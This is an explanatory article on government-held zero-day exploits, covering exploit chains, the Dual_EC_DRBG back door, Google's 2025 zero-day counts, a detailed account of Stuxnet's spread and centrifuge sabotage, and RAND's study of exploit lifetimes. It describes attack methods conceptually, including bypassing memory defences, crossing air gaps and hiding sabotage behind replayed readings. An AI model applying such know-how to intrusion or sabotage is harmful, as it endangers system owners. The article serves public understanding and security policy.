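# Zero-Day Exploits Held by Intelligence Agencies and the Difficulty of Building Systems Without Them

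## What zero-day exploits are and why states keep them

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make a system do what its owner does not allow. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the product's maker does not know about, so no patch (a corrected version) exists. An exploit is working code that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. Intelligence agencies, armed forces and police in many countries look for zero-days or buy them, keep some secret, and use them to break into phones, computers and networks. The zero-days a government keeps secret for its own use are called its stockpile.

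Nobody is sure where the name "zero-day" comes from. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, mention two older uses. Wartime accounts called the date fixed for an attack "zero day", and file-sharers used the word for a pirated copy that came out on the official release day. Today it is usually explained as meaning that defenders have had zero days to respond. Once the maker has disclosed or patched the flaw, it becomes an n-day, which attackers can still exploit on every system whose owner has not installed the patch.

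### From a bug to a working exploit

A hypothetical photo viewer is written in a language such as C, which leaves the programmer to manage memory. Each photo file contains a caption and a number giving the caption's length. The programmer reserved space for 200 characters, then wrote code that reads the number and copies that many characters into the space without checking that the number is no larger than 200. For years this harms nobody, because ordinary photos have short captions.

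Someone looking for flaws feeds the viewer thousands of malformed photos, and one with a 5,000-character caption crashes it. The extra characters have overwritten whatever was next to the caption in memory. This bug becomes a vulnerability when the person works out that the overwritten memory holds the address where the processor goes for its next instructions, so whoever writes the caption can choose that address.

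An exploit takes more work than that, because modern systems have defences against this kind of error. The operating system loads the viewer at a random place in memory each time, so the attacker does not know which address to write. It also blocks data from running as instructions, so the attacker has to reuse pieces of code that the viewer already contains. And the viewer may run in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a running program can reach, so an attacker with full control of the viewer can reach little except the photo. The attacker therefore needs a second flaw that reveals memory addresses, and a third, in the operating system, to escape the sandbox. Several exploits used in sequence, each getting past one layer of defence, form an exploit chain. Patching any one of the flaws breaks the chain until the attacker finds a replacement.

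Not every flaw in an exploit chain has to be a zero-day. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's review of the zero-days of 2025 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), describes a chain against a SonicWall appliance that companies use for remote access. The first flaw gave an outsider an administrator's session, the second let them run commands, and the third gave them full control of the machine. SonicWall had already patched the first two, and only the third was a zero-day.

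Nor does every target require a chain. The same review covers photos, some apparently sent over WhatsApp, that exploited a memory error in the image-reading library on Samsung phones. Samsung ran the library without a sandbox of its own, and the one error was enough to reach all the pictures and videos in the phone's media store. (Google has not confirmed that this particular flaw was a zero-day when attackers used it, though two zero-days of 2025 worked under identical conditions.)

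Memory errors made up roughly 35% of the zero-days in Google's 2025 data. *Zero Day Attacks* (Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju, 2026) reviewed twenty years of documented incidents and also found that memory corruption was the largest group. Much of the rest consists of missing permission checks, commands injected through input fields, and design flaws. Google's analysts note that software makers have particular trouble detecting design flaws, because the software works as its designers intended.

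### The life of a zero-day

Bilge and Dumitras describe a vulnerability's life cycle as a series of dates. A programmer introduces the flaw (t_v), attackers begin to exploit it (t_e), the maker discovers it (t_d), someone discloses it to the public (t_0), the maker releases a patch (t_p), and the owners of all affected systems finish installing the patch (t_a). These dates always satisfy t_v < t_d ≤ t_p < t_a and t_d ≤ t_0, but the rest of the order can vary. A zero-day attack is one that begins before public disclosure (t_e < t_0). In most cases, it is impossible to establish whether the attackers or the maker found the flaw first.

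Definitions of a zero-day differ slightly. Bilge and Dumitras stop counting a flaw as a zero-day once it is publicly disclosed, while Google counts any flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available, including flaws the maker knew about but had not yet fixed.

Bilge and Dumitras estimated how long attackers exploit a vulnerability before it is publicly disclosed. They took malicious files that the antivirus company Symantec had linked to known vulnerabilities and searched its download records from 11 million real computers for the first appearance of each file. A file that appeared before the disclosure date counted as evidence of a zero-day attack. They found 18 vulnerabilities exploited this way, disclosed between 2008 and 2011. The attacks had run for an average of 312 days before disclosure, with a range of 19 days to 30 months, and 11 of the 18 vulnerabilities had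 not previously been linked to zero-day attacks. Attacks on 15 of them reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million machines. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to five orders of magnitude as other attackers began using the flaws.

These figures are old, and they cover only Windows and Windows software. The method also missed most of the zero-days that Symantec's own analysts had listed for those years. Bilge and Dumitras treat their durations as lower bounds, since some attacks probably began before the records did.

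Newer public data has not produced a better answer. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, assembled every machine-readable date they could find for 3,758 exploited vulnerabilities. Only 15.7% had a dated patch, and none had a published date for when the maker was told. Most of the "exploitation" dates were the day a catalogue listed the flaw. In 59 cases the patch evidence came after the exploitation evidence, by a median of 7.6 days, but that gap mostly measures the time from a catalogue entry to a distributor's fix. Such records do not cover the months before anyone noticed an attack.

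### Flaws and planted back doors

A zero-day is usually an accidental flaw, whereas a back door is a weakness that someone added deliberately. The best-documented suspected back door is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardised in 2006. Encryption software uses random numbers to create its keys, so anyone who can predict those numbers can work out the keys.

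The generator has two public constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying such a point by a whole number is easy, and working out afterwards which number somebody used is, as far as anyone knows, infeasible. The generator also keeps a secret number s. In each round it computes sQ and releases most of that point's x-coordinate as its output; it then computes sP, whose x-coordinate becomes the next secret. Now suppose that whoever chose the constants knows a number d such that P = dQ. From one output he can recover sQ, and then

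d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP,

which gives him the next secret and with it every later output. The generator holds back a few bits of each output, but not many. In one commercial product that Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, took apart, the attacker had to try only 2^16 candidates, about 65,000. Without d, the outputs remain unpredictable. An ordinary memory error serves anyone who finds it; this weakness serves only the holder of a key. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, has a term for that property: "nobody but us".

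The constants came from the NSA, according to Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer who co-wrote the standard, in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces a 2004 email in which a colleague told Kelsey that Q could be generated in a way that ruled out a hidden d, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly explained the trapdoor in 2007. NIST kept the algorithm, replying that it had no evidence that anyone held the secret number. In September 2013 the New York Times reported that classified NSA memos appeared to confirm the suspicion, and in December Reuters reported that the agency had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in its software. RSA denied the allegation (Entrust, *Dual EC DRBG Concerns Hit Media Again*, 2013). NIST (2014) then removed the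 algorithm from its draft guidance.

It is mathematically certain that a suitable d exists. The email and the memos are strong evidence that the NSA kept it, but not proof. Project Bullrun, the website of researchers who worked on the case, expressly leaves open whether anyone built the generator as a back door.

The case of Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment, shows how weak a guarantee "nobody but us" is. Juniper had used Dual_EC_DRBG in its firewalls since 2008, with its own value of Q. In 2012 somebody gained access to Juniper's source code and replaced that Q with another. Checkoway and colleagues found that whoever knew the matching d could decrypt traffic passing through the devices. No test of the output could have revealed the change, because the numbers looked as random as before. Juniper discovered it in December 2015, after shipping the altered code for more than three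 years. For Juniper's customers, the back door was in effect a zero-day, because their equipment had a vulnerability that its maker did not know about.

### Who holds zero-days, and for what

Senior American intelligence officials told Congress in early 2017 that more than 30 countries were adopting offensive cyber capabilities, according to *It's Time for the International Community to Get Serious About Vulnerability Equities* (Charlet, Romanosky and Thompson, 2017). The paper lists their missions as intelligence, military operations and law enforcement. A signals-intelligence agency wants to read a foreign ministry's messages for years without anyone noticing. A military unit may want to disable a system at a chosen moment, and the police want the contents of a suspect's phone. In the private trade around these agencies, contractors write exploits, brokers buy them from researchers and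 resell them, and commercial surveillance vendors sell governments complete tools for breaking into phones and computers.

These holders all keep their exploits secret because an exploit for a widely used product works on every copy of it, and telling the maker would lead to a fix for all of them, including the adversary's. Secrecy also leaves the holder's own citizens exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw, and some governments have formal rules for weighing that risk against the value of the exploit. Using a zero-day is also risky because a victim who notices the attack may capture the code.

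### Google's count for 2025

Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025. Products for end users, mainly operating systems, had 47 of them. The other 43 were in products for organisations, the highest number and share that Google has recorded for that category. Nearly half of those 43 were in security and networking equipment, such as firewalls and gateways. Browsers accounted for less than a tenth of the total.

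| Zero-days exploited | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100 | 78 | 90 |
| In operating systems, desktop and mobile | 33 | 31 | 39 |
| In mobile devices | 17 | 9 | 15 |
| Attributed to espionage groups linked to China | 12 | 5 | at least 10 |
| Attributed to financially motivated groups | 10 | 5 | 9 |

For the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors and their customers than to states' own espionage groups. Many of those customers are governments, so the shift reflects states' reliance on vendors more than a decline in their use of zero-days.

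The count of 90 covers only flaws that somebody detected and disclosed, and all of them have patches, so it excludes any zero-day that is still secret. Most routers and firewalls cannot run the monitoring software that companies install on their computers, and Google thinks its count of 14 for these edge devices is too low. Google suspects that the count of browser exploits fell both because browsers have become harder to attack and because attackers hide better. The count of mobile flaws rose partly because some attacks chain three or more flaws together, and partly because researchers recovered more of those chains whole. Jibunoh and colleagues add that some of the largest public collections of zero-day attacks leave out hardware flaws. The count of 90 is a sound minimum for the number of zero-days in use, but it is of almost no use for estimating the size of any stockpile.

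### Do states need them?

States mostly do not rely on zero-days to break into networks, according to Rob Joyce, then head of Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's hacking unit. He made a rare public appearance at a security conference in January 2016 to give the talk *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* (2016). Motherboard's *NSA's Hacker-in-Chief* reported him as saying that patience and focus get an attacker in without zero-days, although people imagine that states run on an "engine of zero-days".

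The Register's *NSA's top hacking boss explains how to protect your network* (2016) lists the easier routes Joyce described: infected email attachments, administrators' passwords left inside scripts, and known flaws that nobody had patched. He also mentioned laptops that employees take home, where their children install games on them. NSA teams that tested a network, reported its weaknesses and came back two years later found the same weaknesses. Joyce said the NSA's own collection of zero-days was very small.

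Outsiders cannot check that last claim, and Joyce had reason to make it while his agency was under criticism for hoarding vulnerabilities. Schneier on Security's *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (2016) expressed open scepticism about it that August. The rest of his argument is more credible because it matches what defenders find. In investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, exploited vulnerabilities are now the most common way in, ahead of stolen passwords and phishing. However, that category includes n-days, which Joyce had named among his easy routes.

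He limited this claim, though, to "big corporate networks". A company with thousands of employees will always have a careless one. An attacker won't find a forgotten script or a contractor's login on a cautious person's fully patched phone, or on a network with few users and strict rules, so a zero-day may be the only remote way in. Google's data fits this for phones, where surveillance vendors keep extending their exploit chains to get past each new defence. It fits less well for firewalls and gateways, the target of just over half of the zero-days that Google attributed to state espionage groups. Common flaws in that equipment are elementary, such as missing checks on input, and it attracts attackers because hardly anyone monitors it. So states do use zero-days on badly built products when those products give them a good enough position in the network.

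### What a well-resourced attacker has

A state trying to get into a particular system differs from a criminal more in resources than in skill. It has the money to buy exploits and copies of the target's equipment to test them on. Having time may matter more than having money. "We'll poke and we'll poke and we'll wait and we'll wait," Joyce said. The opening his unit waited for could be as brief as the hour in which a company gives a supplier remote access to fix a program. A state also has the staff to study its target during the wait, and Joyce claimed that his people often knew a network better than those who had designed it. In remarks quoted by the International Business Times, he warned that if 97 things pass a security test and three obscure ones fail, a state will go for those three.

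A state can also recruit, coerce or plant an insider, such as an employee or contractor with access to the target. Or it can compromise the supply chain, the companies and standards bodies whose work the target uses. The altered constant at Juniper was a supply-chain attack, and Juniper has never disclosed whether an insider or an intruder made the change. Google describes a more recent variant in which spies linked to China broke into technology companies in 2025 and took intellectual property, possibly including source code, which they could search for new zero-days in those companies' products.

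The last resource is freedom from prosecution. A criminal who fails risks arrest, but an intelligence officer who works from his own country, on orders, can keep trying, and the defender has to stop every attempt.

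## Stuxnet and the attack on a disconnected facility

Stuxnet is a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. Its creators built it to damage the gas centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium-enrichment plant. A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas in a thin rotor so fast that the lighter and heavier kinds of uranium separate. Pipes at Natanz joined 164 centrifuges into a unit called a cascade. An air gap, meaning a physical separation from other networks, kept the control systems off the internet.

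VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, reported Stuxnet in June 2010, at least a year after the worm began to spread. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from two technical reports. Symantec's dossier, last revised in February 2011, analyzes the code. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) combines the code with what Langner could find out about the plant. Both reports relied on copies of the worm, so they explain what the code was meant to do much better than what it did at Natanz.

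### Getting across the gap

An industrial controller is a small computer that opens valves or sets the speed of motors. Engineers write its program on a Windows PC, often a laptop, plug the PC into the controller, load the program and unplug. Anyone who infected an engineer's PC would therefore reach the controllers the next time the engineer updated them. Stuxnet targeted Siemens controllers, which engineers program with the company's Step 7 software.

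The oldest known version worked this way. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found in *Stuxnet 0.5* that it was circulating by November 2007 and spread only through infected Step 7 project files. Langner concludes that somebody had to install it on an engineer's machine or pass on a USB stick with an infected file. The 2009 version could spread by itself, and he suspects that the attackers had by then lost their direct access to the plant's authorised staff.

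Every copy of Stuxnet's later versions recorded the computers it had passed through. Symantec used these records from 3,280 samples to trace 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones. Those ten occurred between June 2009 and May 2010 in five organisations that all had a presence in Iran. The attackers infected one organisation in three separate attempts and another in two. At a third organisation, somebody put the same infected USB stick into three computers on one day.

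Symantec speculates that a contractor or an insider carried Stuxnet into the plant, probably on a removable drive. Langner is more definite, writing that the attackers infected contractors, whose security was worse than the plant's, and that the contractors carried their laptops and USB sticks inside and connected them to the plant's most critical systems. Nobody has published evidence of a particular visit, but the repeated attacks on the same few organisations fit his account.

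### The Windows flaws and the stolen certificates

Symantec counted four Microsoft vulnerabilities that Stuxnet exploited before Microsoft had patched them. The best known involved shortcut files, whose icons Windows can load from other files. According to Softpedia's *Security update corrects the way DLL files are handled*, the attackers' shortcuts pointed to a file of malicious code, which Windows ran while fetching the icon. Opening the folder of an infected USB stick was enough to trigger this, even on a computer where the administrator had switched off Autorun, the feature that starts programs from a newly inserted drive.

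The second flaw was in the print spooler, the service that queues documents for printing. It let an infected computer write a copy of the worm into the system folder of another computer on the same local network and run it there. The other two flaws let the worm gain full control of a computer even when it started with only an ordinary user's privileges.

Stuxnet could also spread in several ways without a zero-day. It exploited a Windows vulnerability that Microsoft had patched in October 2008, and it logged in to Siemens's monitoring software, WinCC, with a password that Siemens had written into the product. Infected computers on a local network compared their versions of Stuxnet and passed on the newest, so an update could reach machines that never went online.

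Stuxnet used a driver to hide its files on USB sticks. Windows trusts a driver more readily if it carries a known company's digital signature, and from January 2010 the attackers signed theirs with a certificate belonging to Realtek, a chip maker. Verisign revoked that certificate on 16 July 2010. The next day the security company Eset identified a Stuxnet driver signed with a certificate belonging to another chip maker, JMicron. The two companies have offices near each other, so Symantec suggests that someone may have entered both premises and stolen the certificates, though this is speculation.

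### What happened to the rotors

On a PC with Step 7, Stuxnet replaced the file of routines that the software uses to communicate with controllers. The replacement passed calls to 93 of the 109 routines on to the original file and intercepted calls to the other 16, including those that read and write the controller's program. An engineer who checked the program therefore saw a clean copy. Langner points out that at this level the attackers used legitimate features of the Siemens products, which a manufacturer cannot patch quickly.

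The code then checked that it was in the right plant. It looked for at least 33 frequency converters from either a Finnish or an Iranian manufacturer. These converters are power supplies that set the speed of a motor. The motors had to be running between 807 and 1,210 Hz, where one hertz is one turn of the rotor per second. After about 13 days at those speeds, the code raised the converters to 1,410 Hz for 15 minutes and then let normal operation resume. About 27 days later it lowered them to 2 Hz and then raised them to 1,064 Hz, which took 50 minutes. The two attacks then alternated.

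Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, compared these numbers with the centrifuge. Its nominal speed, according to an official who followed the Iranian programme, was exactly 1,064 Hz. At 1,410 Hz the wall of the rotor would move at 443 metres per second, and the aluminium tube breaks at about 440 to 450. But the rotor would probably not have got that far. The code made the converters accelerate by 0.3525 Hz per second, and in 15 minutes that adds

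0.3525 × 900 ≈ 317 Hz.

A rotor that started at 1,064 Hz would reach 1,381 Hz, and one that started at 1,007 Hz, where Iran often ran its centrifuges, would reach 1,324 Hz. Either rotor might still break, because rotors vibrate violently at certain speeds and can fail each time they pass through one. The slow-down attack relied on the same effect, but it may have ended before the rotor had slowed by even 200 Hz.

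Langner thinks the attackers wanted this uncertainty. Iran's centrifuges were an obsolete design that often broke anyway, so a moderate increase in breakages would look like the usual trouble. The 2007 version had the same aim but worked by raising the pressure in the centrifuges. It closed valves so that gas flowed in but could not get out, and it falsified the calibration of the pressure sensors so that the relief valves stayed shut. Meanwhile, it showed the operators a 21-second recording of normal readings on a loop.

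Popular accounts usually describe that recording as part of the speed attack, but Langner says this is wrong. In his analysis, the later code suspended the controller's own program, so the speed stored in memory stayed at its last normal value. Symantec, however, says the speed attack replayed stored frequencies to the WinCC monitoring software. In both accounts, a screen showing the rotor speed would have looked normal to operators. Langner adds that staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard the change in speed if they had taken off their ear protection.

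### How many centrifuges broke

The usual estimate is that Stuxnet broke about 1,000 centrifuges. Albright and his co-authors, at a Washington think-tank, derived it from the quarterly inspection reports of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In June 2009, 12 of the 18 cascades in one section of the plant were enriching uranium. By November only six were. By February 2010 Iran had disconnected 11 cascades, containing 1,804 centrifuges. Albright and his co-authors infer that Iran replaced about 1,000 broken centrifuges, out of a peak of 8,692 installed in the whole plant.

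The assessment that Stuxnet may have destroyed centrifuges at Natanz was preliminary. Up to a tenth of these centrifuges failed every year in normal operation. A bad batch of parts could also explain the losses, though not why the machines ran for so long first. The assessment also did not confirm that Natanz used the two makes of frequency converter that Stuxnet targeted, because Iran had not declared its converters to the IAEA. President Ahmadinejad said in November 2010 that software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges". The head of Iran's atomic agency said his staff had caught the virus before it did any harm.

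In its February 2011 update, the think-tank was more confident that Stuxnet had destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). The think-tank also found that Iran's stock of enriched uranium had kept growing. Iran Times quotes its conclusion that destroying centrifuges by cyber attack may be harder than people think. Langner puts the setback at two years, which is hard to reconcile with the rise in production during the same months, although output might have risen faster without the worm. He concedes that the breakages could have had another cause. The figure of 1,000 is therefore roughly the number of centrifuges Iran replaced in the relevant months, and nobody outside Iran knows how many of them Stuxnet broke.

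### The attribution to the United States and Israel

The attribution of Stuxnet comes mainly from journalists' sources. CodeProject's *Stuxnet Malware Analysis Paper* recounts that The New York Times described it as a joint American and Israeli operation, which Israel had tested at its Dimona nuclear complex. In June 2012 the newspaper's David Sanger published a fuller account. Langner estimates that five to ten senior officials talked to Sanger for it, and writes that they were eager to boast. The operation's alleged code name was Olympic Games.

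The code itself gives weaker evidence of who was responsible. One file path contains the word "myrtus", which some readers connected with Esther, the Jewish queen whose Hebrew name means myrtle. It could equally stand for "my RTUs", a kind of industrial controller, and Symantec warned that attackers like to implicate somebody else.

Neither government has officially confirmed taking part, so accounts of how they divided the work and of the test at Dimona rest on unnamed sources. The attribution is still very likely correct, given the target, the cost and the number of officials who talked.

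A discovery in 2026 makes an American role a little more plausible. The security company SentinelOne described fast16, a sabotage program from 2005 whose name also appears in a leak of NSA hacking tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Identify Fast16 Sabotage Malware That Pre-Dates Stuxnet* explains that fast16 introduced small errors into the results of engineering simulation software, including a program that Iran is believed to have used. If SentinelOne is right about its origin, the United States was already trying this kind of sabotage before Stuxnet.

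### Old flaws that nobody had fixed

An exploit for the shortcut flaw had existed for at least two years when Microsoft patched the flaw in August 2010. Kaspersky's *A Fanny Equation* describes a worm called Fanny, apparently compiled in July 2008, which used both the shortcut flaw and a privilege flaw that later appeared in the 2009 version of Stuxnet. Both were zero-days at the time. Kaspersky attributes Fanny to a spying operation it calls the Equation Group. Similar coding habits in the two worms suggest that their developers shared the exploits, so this is probably not a case of rediscovery, where two parties find the same flaw independently. RAND later tried to measure rediscovery.

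Kaspersky had a copy of Fanny by December 2008 but did not recognise what it was until 2014. The worm passed for a variant of Zlob, a large family of ordinary criminal malware that analysts seldom examine closely. One component installed itself clumsily, as a criminal program would, apparently because Fanny's developers wanted automatic scanners to flag it and nobody to study it further. Microsoft's 2010 patch was also incomplete, and the company had to fix the flaw again in March 2015, according to Virus Bulletin's *The ghost of Stuxnet past* (2015).

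The security magazine Hakin9 had published the details of the print-spooler flaw in April 2009. Microsoft patched it 17 months later, after Symantec had found it in Stuxnet. The flaw was therefore a zero-day under Google's definition when Stuxnet used it, but not under Bilge and Dumitras's.

### What the air gap cost the attackers

Stuxnet crossed the air gap at Natanz, but the gap made the operation slower and much harder to control. The attackers could not send commands to the target machines, so the worm had to carry everything it needed for the sabotage. They also had to wait for someone to take it inside. Langner argues that they could not call off the attack, because the worm contained no command for removing its code from an infected controller.

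The air gap also helped to expose the attackers. Because they had no direct connection to the plant, they had to release a worm that spread through every network its carriers visited, infecting many computers that were not targets. By late September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected machines, some 60% of them in Iran.

A stricter air gap, with a properly enforced ban on outside USB sticks, would have blocked the shortcut exploit. It would have done less against the 2007 version, which travelled inside the project files that engineers routinely load onto controllers. Somebody has to bring such files into any plant that changes its programs, and Langner thinks nobody could have told an infected file from a legitimate one without extreme forensic effort.

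Air gaps do not stop spying either. Fanny set aside about a megabyte of hidden space on each USB stick, where it stored details of the disconnected computers it visited. When the stick next reached an infected machine with internet access, the operators could collect the information and leave new commands for the disconnected computers. This was extremely slow, but a state mapping a closed network can wait. Kaspersky thinks Fanny may have mapped some of Stuxnet's later targets.

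### Knowing the plant

The zero-days got Stuxnet onto Windows computers, but to break the centrifuges the attackers also needed to know how Iran had grouped the 164 centrifuges of a cascade into 15 stages, which converters drove them, and how the pressure controllers worked. Langner argues that they must have tested the attack on a working cascade filled with real uranium hexafluoride, because empty centrifuges behave differently. Symantec guessed that the work took five to ten core developers six months and required a copy of the control equipment.

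One objection is that much of this information was public. Langner reconstructed the plant largely from Iranian television and photographs of a presidential visit in 2008. But development of the first version may have begun in 2005, and the worm was circulating by 2007, so the attackers must have had another source. Langner raises a better objection, which is that Natanz was an unusual target. Power stations and chemical plants use standard equipment in similar arrangements, so an attacker who has worked at one already knows a good deal about the others.

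The dates also suggest that people overrate the shortcut exploit, the most famous of the zero-days. The centrifuges that Albright and his co-authors counted broke by early 2010 at the latest. Symantec first saw the shortcut exploit in a version from March 2010. The June 2009 version spread by USB stick through Autorun and had neither that exploit nor a signed driver. Unless there was another version that nobody has found, the attackers did their best-documented damage before they added the shortcut exploit and the stolen certificates. Those additions made the worm spread faster, and Langner thinks the wealth of exploits also made antivirus researchers take notice. Somebody had uploaded the quieter 2007 version to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, about six years before anyone recognised it.

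## RAND's study of two hundred secret exploits

Attackers had an exploit for the Windows shortcut flaw for at least two years before Microsoft patched it, but outsiders could hardly tell whether that was a long time. Earlier research on zero-days had relied on made-up data or on flaws that people had reported to software makers for a reward (The Intercept, 2017). *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the American non-profit research organisation RAND, instead used records of 207 secret exploits that one company had built up between 2002 and 2016.

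Ablon and Bogart call the company that supplied the exploits BUSBY to protect its identity. Some of its researchers had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products, so they treat the collection as a stand-in for what a capable state might hold. BUSBY held back another 20 to 30 exploits because of operations then under way. The Intercept described the exploits as in active use, which is probably an overstatement, because one exploit-development group told Ablon and Bogart that half of the exploits it wrote went unused.

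### What became of the flaws

Three analysts spent a week reading BUSBY's code and documentation. For each exploit, they tried to find out when BUSBY found the flaw and judged it worth exploiting, when the exploit first worked reliably, and when, if ever, an outsider made the flaw public. For the last date, they searched advisories, databases and mailing lists for 30 to 45 minutes per flaw.

| Fate of the flaw by March 2016 | Exploits |
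| --- | --- |
| Still secret, in a product that its maker maintains | 66 |
| Still secret, in a product that will never get another patch | 13 |
| An outsider found it, and a patch or advisory followed | 69 |
| An outsider described it in public, but no patch or advisory followed | 6 |
| BUSBY itself disclosed it | 8 |
| The maker rewrote the code and removed the flaw unknowingly | 21 |
| Uncertain | 24 |

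Ablon and Bogart call the first two groups alive (38%) and the next three dead (40%). The remaining 22% are in between. They compare a flaw that disappeared in a rewrite to a zombie, because it still works against anyone who runs the old version. Their summary describes more than half of the flaws as publicly unknown, which is true only if the in-between cases are counted with the living ones.

Even the term "dead" is imprecise. Some outsiders posted a flaw on a mailing list as an ordinary bug, apparently without realising it was a security problem. One public database entry described a flaw as a way to crash a program, while BUSBY was using the same flaw to gain higher privileges. In another case, Microsoft patched a flaw in its own product, but the same code remained unpatched in another company's product.

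### How long a secret lasts

Ablon and Bogart estimated the flaws' lifetimes with Kaplan-Meier estimation, a method medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Averaging the lifetimes of only the dead flaws would give much too low a figure, because it leaves out the flaws that were still secret when the study ended. Each time a flaw dies, Kaplan-Meier estimation multiplies the survival probability by the share of flaws under observation that did not die.

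In an example with four flaws, the first dies after one year. The second is still secret when the study ends, but its owner found it only two years earlier. The third dies after three years, and the fourth is still secret after six. At year one, three of the four survive, so the probability of survival falls to 0.75. By year three, only two flaws are still under observation and one of them dies, so the probability falls to 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. The second flaw is included for the two years it was observed, then leaves the calculation without counting as a death.

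For this analysis, Ablon and Bogart kept the 127 exploits that had a known starting date and were either still secret in a maintained product or disclosed by an outsider. A quarter were disclosed within 1.51 years and half within 5.07 years, while a quarter stayed secret for more than 9.53 years. The last figure rests on few cases, because BUSBY had found only 42 of its 207 flaws by the end of 2006, and none found later could have reached that age before the study ended.

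The survival curve never reached zero, so Ablon and Bogart had to assume that a flaw runs the same risk of disclosure on every day of its life in order to calculate an average. Under that assumption, the average life is the total time under observation divided by the 63 deaths, which gives 6.9 years (95% confidence interval: 5.4 to 8.8). A constant risk with that average would mean that a quarter of the flaws died within 2.0 years, half within 4.8 and three quarters within 9.6. This fits the data fairly well, though BUSBY's flaws died a little faster at the start.

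The 6.9-year average runs from BUSBY's discovery of a flaw to its public disclosure. It doesn't include the time the flaw had already spent in the code, and the exploit may have stopped working on new versions before disclosure. The exploits that BUSBY held back were probably still secret, so including them would have raised the average. The figure is about eight times the 312 days that Bilge and Dumitras found between first attack and disclosure, but their sample contained only flaws disclosed within a four-year period, which excluded any that stayed secret.

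Ablon and Bogart looked for a trait that predicts how long a flaw lasts, which would let an agency keep the longest-lasting flaws and disclose the rest. They found none that passed a statistical test. Flaws in open-source software lasted 6.5 years on average, and flaws in closed software lasted 6.9. Linux flaws averaged 8.6 years and Windows flaws 6.4, but the confidence intervals were so wide that the difference may be chance. With 63 deaths spread over many categories, the study could have detected only a very large effect.

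Writing the exploit took little time by comparison, with a median of 22 days from finding the flaw to having a reliable exploit. Almost a third took a week or less, a tenth took more than 90 days, and the slowest took 955 days because of problems with reliability. These figures leave out the search for the flaw, which usually takes longer, according to the researchers Ablon and Bogart interviewed. Even so, if a flaw lasted only 18 months after it was found, its exploit would typically have been ready for use for well over a year.

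### Fifty flaws after one year and after five

Ablon and Bogart also calculated how often others rediscovered BUSBY's flaws. They imagined an owner who checks the stockpile at regular intervals and throws out any flaws that have become public since the last check. With yearly checks, the median loss was 5.76% of the stockpile.

For a stockpile of 50 flaws, that rate gives

50 × 0.0576 ≈ 3 flaws lost in one year, and

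50 × (1 − 0.9424⁵) ≈ 13 flaws lost in five years.

The survival curve gives a very different result. Half of all flaws are dead at about five years, which would be 25 of the 50, and 13 would be dead after only 18 months. A constant loss of 5.76% a year would also mean an average life of about 17 years rather than 6.9, which would require a loss of 13.5% a year.

Both figures come from the same company's exploits, but neither can be derived from the other. The yearly rate is a median over calendar years. If a stockpile loses 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30% in five successive years, the median loss is 6% and the mean is 10%, and the owner needs the mean to estimate how many flaws to expect to lose. BUSBY's yearly rates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points, which was larger than the median. The two calculations also used different sets of exploits. The yearly rate counted rewritten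 and uncertain cases in the stockpile's total but not as losses, while the survival analysis excluded them. And a stockpile several years old contains many flaws that have already survived their riskiest period, so it may lose fewer each year than 50 new ones would.

The median becomes more misleading as the interval between checks shrinks. It was 0.87% for checks every 90 days and zero for checks every 30 days, because in most months no flaw became public. Therefore, 25 is a better estimate than 13 of how many of 50 new flaws will be public in five years.

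Neither number includes rediscoveries that the finder kept secret. A foreign agency that finds the same flaw has every reason to keep it secret, as BUSBY did, and the flaw then still counts as alive. Ablon and Bogart wanted to compare BUSBY's collection with an adversary's but could not get one, so they assumed that public disclosures could stand in for it. They admit that this assumption is weak. An adversary with similar skills and targets might know about more of BUSBY's flaws than the public does.

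### A higher rate from bug reports

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) estimated rediscovery using flaws reported to the makers rather than secret exploits. They counted how many serious flaws in the bug records of four products had been reported by at least two independent parties.

| Product | Years | Serious flaws | With a second report | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
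| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Second reports usually came soon after the first. Within three months, 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws had been reported again. Herr and colleagues compare these figures with RAND's rates of 0.87% for 90 days and 5.76% for a year, which they reject as too low.

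RAND's use of medians explains part of the gap. An average life of 6.9 years implies a rate of 13.5% a year, which is within the range that Herr and colleagues report for their three larger products. But the same average life implies only about 3.5% over 90 days, so a real difference remains in the early months.

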